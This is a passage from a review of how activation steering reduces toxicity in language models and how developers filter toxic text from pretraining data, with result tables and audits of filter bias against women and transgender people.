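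The lowest scores are also too low to rank methods by. A score of 0.12% across five runs of 1,000 trials represents only six continuations, and DeepMind found from human ratings that false alarms can outnumber correct detections when toxic text is this rare.

### Choosing the examples that define toxicity

The directions above come from averages in which every example counts equally. A comment that contains one swear word then affects the direction as much as a sustained threat does. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, weight the examples by their influence, using much the same calculation that IF-Guide applies to training tokens. In each layer, the score of example m is

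S_m = −qᵀ (G + δI)⁻¹ ∇L_m

where ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on the example. The vector q is an average gradient that describes how the weights would have to change to make toxic completions more likely than civil ones. G approximates the matrix of second derivatives, I is the identity matrix, and δ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. After putting the scores on a common scale, the program turns them into weights that sum to 1:

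w_m = exp(S_m/τ) / Σ exp(S_j/τ)

A small τ puts most of the weight on a few examples, and a large one makes the weights nearly equal. The program then changes each activation a by the rule

a′ = a + γ(αa + β − a)

where γ is the strength, and α and β are the numbers that best map the weighted toxic activations onto the civil ones.

Suppose two toxic comments have activations of 5 and 1, civil comments average 1, and α = 1. With equal weights, the toxic average is 3, so full-strength steering subtracts 2. If the comment at 5 has a weight of 0.9 and the other has 0.1, the toxic average becomes 4.6 and steering subtracts 3.6.

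The team calls this version IF-Act and the unweighted one Act. They also applied the weights to LinEAS. The next table gives the share of continuations that a language model judged toxic in the Jigsaw test, the perplexity of the output, and MMLU accuracy.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B, toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 27.11 | 55.0% | 26.8% | 25.06 | 56.2% |
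| Act | 8.3% | 27.45 | 52.4% | 25.7% | 24.57 | 51.7% |
| IF-Act | 3.1% | 31.13 | 43.8% | 17.7% | 27.79 | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 27.69 | 52.0% | 10.1% | 24.67 | 55.4% |
| IF-LinEAS | 1.8% | 27.58 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 25.76 | 55.4% |

Weighting made LinEAS more effective without lowering MMLU accuracy, and it halved the remaining toxicity in the Llama model. Perplexity alone is not a reliable measure of how much steering harms a model's abilities. IF-Act raised the Llama model's perplexity by only 11% but lowered its MMLU score to near the 25% expected from guessing.

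The benefit of weighting is less certain on other prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, the RoBERTa classifier flagged 0.8% of Gemma's continuations with weighted LinEAS and 0.6% with the unweighted version.

### Asking the model to be civil

A plain instruction costs almost nothing, so steering should at least do better than that. In a test by Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, it didn't. They used an instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B and measured how often each method succeeded on a toxicity task:

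| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Instruction only | 64% |
| Best activation steering, based on ITI | 48% |
| Random direction | 31% |
| Difference between averages | 21% |

The margins of error are about 10 points for most rows, so the instruction's lead over the best steering method is probable but not certain. More troubling, a random direction did at least as well as one computed from examples, which suggests that some of steering's apparent success may come simply from disturbing the model. Guardieiro and colleagues also tried increasing the model's attention to the instruction, but this gave 62%, no better than the instruction alone.

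*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on the base and instruction-trained versions of four models. Activation steering was better than prompting and fine-tuning at removing toxicity, but worse at making a model write about a chosen topic.

The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Macocco and colleagues found that activation steering is far less effective on instruction-trained models than on base models, and Guardieiro and colleagues' result comes from an instruction-trained one. Base models are also less likely to obey a prompt. The 4chan study applied ITI only to base models, and the A-LQR and gating experiments on toxicity appear to use base models too. A company that deploys a chatbot might therefore gain much less from steering than these results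 suggest, with or without toxic pretraining data.

### Prompts on which steering backfires

Steering can make matters worse on some prompts even when the average reduction is large. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how steering changes a model's preference between two answers. On average, steering moved the preference in the intended direction, but it moved the preference in the opposite direction for 29% to 43% of the samples. On the datasets that responded worst, this happened for about half the samples.

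*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts prompts where steering failed by their activations. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not represent the concept for that prompt. If the same happens with toxicity, training on more toxic text might help steering, because the model could learn to recognise insults it currently misses. Both papers study steering in general, so the rates for toxicity may be quite different.

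Toxic pretraining data is unlikely to fix every cause of failure. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several possible ones:

- The direction overlaps with other features.
- A fixed vector is too simple to describe the change a prompt needs.
- Different prompts need different strengths.
- The arrangement of the activations changes with the context.

Adding toxic text to the pretraining data is meant to reduce the overlap. The gate and A-LQR address differences in strength without new pretraining. If strength is the main problem, better steering methods could achieve much of what adding 4chan data achieved with ITI.

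### Effects on other behaviour

Steering can also change behaviours other than the one it targets. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered models on one safety-related behaviour at a time and measured the others. Social behaviour and moral judgement changed the most, by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other models. Reducing one type of bias sometimes worsened another, and the direction of some effects depended on the model.

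Benchmarks detect only part of the ability a model loses through steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) capped how much steering could lower scores on a chosen group of tests, but still found damage to abilities outside that group. The experiments with gated steering, A-LQR and influence weighting measured lost ability mainly with perplexity and MMLU, so they could have missed similar damage.

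Side effects are also hard to predict from the steering directions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which the similarity between two vectors poorly predicted the outcome of steering, and in which making the vectors perpendicular did not stop one behaviour from affecting another. This is a problem for the mechanism proposed in the 4chan study, which defines entanglement by cosine similarity. Even if toxic text made the toxicity direction less similar to neighbouring directions, steering might still do almost as much damage.

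### The experiment that would settle it

These results may not be directly comparable with those of the 4chan study. In that study, weak ITI raised the loss by 0.03 and cut toxicity by 12% to 20% in the model trained on C4 alone, and by 56% to 67% in the model trained with 10% 4chan text. In the gating experiment, ordinary ITI cut toxicity by 35% to 62% and raised the loss by at most 0.05. Ordinary models might therefore seem to fall between those two models.

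The 4chan study's percentages can't be compared with those in the newer papers. The study reports average Perspective scores, while the newer papers mostly report the share of continuations that a classifier labels toxic. If steering lowered every continuation's score from 0.6 to 0.4, the average would fall by a third, but the share above 0.5 would fall from 100% to zero.

Toxicity scores differ between papers even when the model and prompts are the same. With the same RoBERTa classifier, unsteered Gemma 2 2B scored 18.5% on TET prompts in Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' experiment and 13.3% in Dixon and colleagues'. On RealToxicityPrompts, Dixon and colleagues' two judges rated 10.7% and 3.3% of the same model's output toxic. The 4chan models were also trained far less than most current models, and none of the newer papers varied the toxic share of the pretraining data.

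A fair test would apply one modern method to models that differ only in their share of toxic pretraining data. Researchers could pretrain models on C4 with 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% toxic text, using the same total number of tokens and several seeds for each mix. They would add gated LinEAS or A-LQR to every model, compute the steering directions from text unrelated to the test prompts, and vary the steering strength. They would then plot toxicity against lost ability for each model, measuring ability with MMLU, human ratings and perplexity. They should also count the prompts that steering made worse, compare steering with a plain instruction, and repeat everything after instruction training.

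If the curves coincided, better steering would have made the extra toxic text unnecessary. If the 10% model still wrote less toxic text at the same loss of ability, the advantage found with ITI would not be due only to ITI being an older, weaker method. Even if the curves coincided on average, steering might backfire on fewer prompts with the 10% model, and a developer could then reasonably want some toxic text in the data.

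## What developers of open models do with toxic text

Developers have had to choose what to do with toxic text without such an experiment, and some have published what they did. None of their reports compares filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, so they can't show whether toxic text helps. They do describe the filters used on real corpora, and many of these filters target pornography more than insults.

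### Meta's choice not to filter Llama 2

In 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of base and chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the accompanying report, Meta excluded some sites with a lot of personal information but did no further filtering. It gives three reasons:

- An unfiltered model is more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech.
- Heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups.
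- The chat model needs fewer examples during safety tuning.

The filtering experiments support the first two reasons, although mild filters weakened toxicity detection only slightly. The third reason resembles the argument Li and colleagues later made for adding 4chan posts. Meta writes that it observed this effect, but the report's safety chapter gives no figures.

The three papers that Meta cites don't contain the figures either. Welbl and colleagues steered filtered and unfiltered models but did no safety tuning. Xu and colleagues studied harm to minority dialects and identity terms. Korbak and colleagues concluded that developers should not let a model learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it, which is closer to an argument against Meta's choice.

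Meta's corpus may also have contained little toxic text. The team scored a 10% sample of the English documents with HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities, after fine-tuning it on ToxiGen. About 0.2% of the documents scored 0.5 or more, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training data on a different classifier, Perspective.

The scoring method lowers that figure, because the team scored each line separately and averaged the results. A page with two lines at 0.95 and eighteen at 0.05 averages 0.14 and doesn't count as toxic. Earlier cleaning may have lowered the figure too. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the Allen Institute for AI's open corpus, summarises Meta's disclosures about Llama 2's data and lists no named sources for that data, so outsiders can't check whether it had already been filtered.

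### What the chat models' scores show

Meta used ToxiGen statements as prompts and measured the percentage of toxic continuations. It ran the same test on Falcon and MPT, two other families of open models.

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% |
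| Falcon, 7 billion | 14.53% | 7.89% |
| MPT, 7 billion | 22.32% | 16.33% |

Post-training removed practically all the toxicity this test detects in Llama 2, at every model size. A base model's high score is therefore a poor guide to the toxicity of the chat model a developer can make from it.

However, this test is much easier to pass than tests that take the worst of 25 continuations. Meta generated text at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most likely token. A token half as likely as the best one at a temperature of 1 becomes about a thousand times less likely than the best one (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), so rare toxic continuations almost never appear. Human raters found violations in about 4% of the 34-billion-parameter chat model's responses to roughly 2,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. Those violations include crime and bad medical advice as well as hate.

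The table might seem to support Meta's third reason. Falcon had the least toxic of the three 7-billion-parameter base models but ended up more toxic than Llama 2. Its developers had also filtered their data, using rules and a blocklist of web addresses, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports.

But the companies post-trained their models differently. Meta's extensive safety training began with a few thousand written demonstrations and continued with reinforcement learning, guided by a separate model that scored safety. The base models' scores don't correspond to how their training data was filtered either. The 40-billion-parameter Falcon scored 23.44%, nearly 9 points above the smaller Falcon and higher than two of the four Llama 2 models.

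Meta ran half of the experiment needed to test its claim. It trained six versions of a Llama 2 model on about 900,000 examples of helpful answers plus between 0% and 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Average safety scores rose with the number of safety examples, and helpfulness stayed the same. Meta did not repeat this with an otherwise identical model pretrained on filtered text, which would have shown whether that model needed more safety examples to become equally safe. The drop from about 25% to nearly 0% therefore shows that Meta's post-training worked on an unfiltered model, but it might have worked just as well on a filtered one.

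Meta also shared the base models, and warned developers to add safety measures before using them. Anyone who downloads a base model gets its original toxicity, regardless of how the chat version scores. Unlike Meta, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toxicity of the Commons* that safety work on models with public weights should start with the data, because the developer can't place a safeguard between the model and its users, and others can undo its safety training.

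### Filters aimed at pornography

C4's word list, the best-known filter in a public corpus, removes any page that contains even one listed word. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample of web text, the words that triggered it most often were sexual, such as "sex", "porn" and "nude". The list can also remove harmless text. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all of them about dogs or other animals.

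DeepMind filtered the training data for its Gopher model with Google's SafeSearch, which mainly detects pornography. The developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, removed texts with a high proportion of words typical of pornographic spam. FineWeb, a large open web corpus, excludes pages from blocklisted addresses. Arnett and colleagues, who describe all three, point out that such blocklists remove little other offensive text. A corpus can therefore still contain most of its insults after safety filtering.

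Two other developers dealt with toxicity more directly. The Allen Institute filtered Dolma with one classifier for hate and another for sexual content. For PaLM 2, Google added control tokens to part of the training data using a fixed version of Perspective, which avoids the drift that Pozzobon and colleagues measured. The tokens are a commercial use of the labelling approach behind INST and MEDA.

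### Treating toxic text in old books and newspapers

Arnett and colleagues built their pipeline for Common Corpus, a collection that includes many public-domain books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. A classifier made for web text did badly on this material. It gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words like "fear" and "army".

They created their own classifier, Celadon, in three steps:

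1. People rated a handful of passages from 0 to 3 on five scales: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence. A 3 means that the text openly promotes hatred or calls for violence.
2. The team refined a prompt until the language model Llama 3.1 gave similar ratings, then had it rate 2 million passages in nine languages.
3. They trained Celadon, a model of about 140 million parameters, on roughly 640,000 of these ratings. It works about 40 times as fast as Llama 3.1.

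On held-out passages, Celadon matched Llama 3.1's ratings with an accuracy between 70% and 75% on each scale, weighted to account for the rarity of high ratings. This does not measure agreement with people, who had rated only about 15 passages.

The sum of the five ratings decides what happens to a passage:

| Total | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single rating of 3 | keep unchanged |
| 3 from a single scale, or 4 to 6 | keep, and add a content warning |
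| 7 or more | rewrite |

Llama 3.1 writes the warnings in the language of the passage and explains why the content may be harmful. It rewrites the worst passages, which should remove the toxicity but keep the original style. If a passage contains only a hateful belief, the model replaces it with a rebuttal.

Because the ratings are added up, a more hateful passage can get the milder treatment. A passage that calls for violence against a racial group could score 3 for race and 3 for violence, a total of 6, and stay in the corpus with a warning. A passage with clear but less aggressive bias on several scales could score 2, 2, 2 and 1, a total of 7, and be rewritten. The warnings therefore matter more than they first seem to, because some of the most hateful text is kept with only a warning.

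*Toxicity of the Commons* reports no model trained on the treated text, so the treatment's effect on model toxicity is unknown. The closest evidence comes from *Safety Pretraining*, where adding context and warning tags worked better than deletion. Rewriting historical sources may also teach a model something false about the period, for example by turning a racist editorial into a civil one.

*Common Corpus* (2025) describes the finished collection of about 2 trillion tokens and two small models trained on it. The smaller model was trained on a filtered subset, but the reported tests cover grammar, story endings and everyday reasoning, not toxicity.

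### Open releases since 2025

Three newer releases document their filters in some detail. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of multilingual models from Switzerland. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the Allen Institute's successor to the OLMo models used in earlier experiments. *From Data to Device* (2026) covers ELMOD, a mainly German model for mobile phones.

| Release | Filter for toxic or adult text | Rule | Share removed |
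|---|---|---|---|
| *Apertus* | toxicity classifiers in nine languages | highest-scoring documents in each language | 5% of the filtered collections |
| *Olmo 3* | blocklist of adult and spam sites | any page from a listed site | 84.6% for all heuristic filters together |
| *From Data to Device* | list of profane terms | matching text | 81% for all filters together |

Only the Apertus figure covers the toxicity filter alone. The other two totals also include text that was in the wrong language, repetitive or otherwise unsuitable.

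The Apertus filter removes the most toxic 5% of pages in each language, rather than all pages above a fixed toxicity score. If 1% of the pages in one language were toxic and 10% in another, the filter would delete harmless pages in the first language and leave toxic ones in the second. It also skips code, mathematics and two English collections selected for educational value. One of these collections supplied the general English web text for the first 5 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens.

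The *Apertus* classifiers were trained mostly on Arnett and colleagues' ratings, but with a much stricter definition of toxicity. Any passage with a total above 0 counted as harmful, including many that Arnett and colleagues would leave unchanged. Violence was by far the most common reason for a rating above 0, and Llama 3.1 tended to give such a rating to any description of a violent event. The Apertus filter may therefore remove some ordinary reporting on war and crime. Arnett and colleagues made their ratings because classifiers trained on modern web text failed on historical text, and classifiers trained on historical text could also fail on modern web text.

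*Olmo 3* lists no toxicity classifier among the steps for preparing its web text, although Dolma had one. The team instead sorted the pages into 24 topics, one of them adult content, and into 20 quality levels within each topic. They could then choose how much of each group to include, but abusive comments can appear under any topic.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter to prefer text like OpenWebText and applied it to sentences from the web. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, which raised the share of sentences flagged as harmful by about a quarter (0.69/0.55 ≈ 1.25). This is consistent with Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on higher-quality text wrote more toxic text. Olmo 3's quality classifier might behave differently because it was trained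 on other examples.

### Whose text the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier also counted how many mentions of different groups of people each filter would remove from a corpus. They found sentences that name people with Wikipedia pages and grouped those people by gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain minorities in Western countries.

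| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, above 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

C4's list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men. Pornography accounts for some of this gap, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Perspective had almost no gap at this high threshold, but it removed very little.

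A year later, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) carried out a broader audit in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They searched 102,727 English web documents for sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. They ran four pretraining filters on these sentences, along with three guardrails, which are models that screen requests and answers when a chatbot is in use. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences. The next table gives the share of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

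| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase slur list | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

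The paper concludes that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often, but among the filters, it is mainly C4's word list that does. The slur list and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America, compared with 8.1% for Dolma's classifier. A rate that high suggests many of these sentences came from one kind of page, perhaps pornographic listings.

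The team says it calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't measure the chance that a filter removes an ordinary sentence about a group. Suppose C4's list flags 50 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag 50 different sentences about the first group and 10 about the second. The list's rate is then 50% for the first group and 83% for the second, although it flagged the same number for both.

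The figures don't quite fit that description either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 77%. Either the calculation included some unflagged sentences, or the team used different thresholds at different steps. The finding about women is still credible because the earlier study, which counted all mentions, found the same pattern, but that study doesn't offer the same support for the finding about transgender people.

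Stranisci and colleagues then asked two linguistics students whether they would remove 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged, often because they contained practical information or a political opinion. The team had chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text could be lower. The students agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

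The audit also bears on both parts of Meta's approach. HateBERT flagged almost nothing, even in a set made up largely of sentences that other filters had caught. Meta had fine-tuned its own version, but the 0.2% it found in Llama 2's data may be low partly because the classifier rarely gives high scores. All three guardrails flagged women and transgender people more often than men and cisgender people, so a developer who skips filtering to avoid erasing minorities could reintroduce the problem by adding a guardrail.

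### What closed developers disclose

Most developers of closed models publish too little for a comparison. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of a filter for harmful text in the reports on Claude and Grok-2. The report on Google's Gemini mentions safety filtering "based on our policies" but doesn't give the policies, the threshold or the share of data removed. According to *Dolma*, its makers "know next to nothing" about Claude's pretraining data.

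Developers who release a model's weights don't always document the model better. Among open-weight models, the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral also describe no such filter, and the report on Google's Gemma models mentions filtering only in general terms. Stranisci and Hardmeier searched the reports by keyword and may have missed descriptions published elsewhere. Their survey, which predates the models of 2026, shows that developers had been publishing less about their data filters and relying more on post-training.
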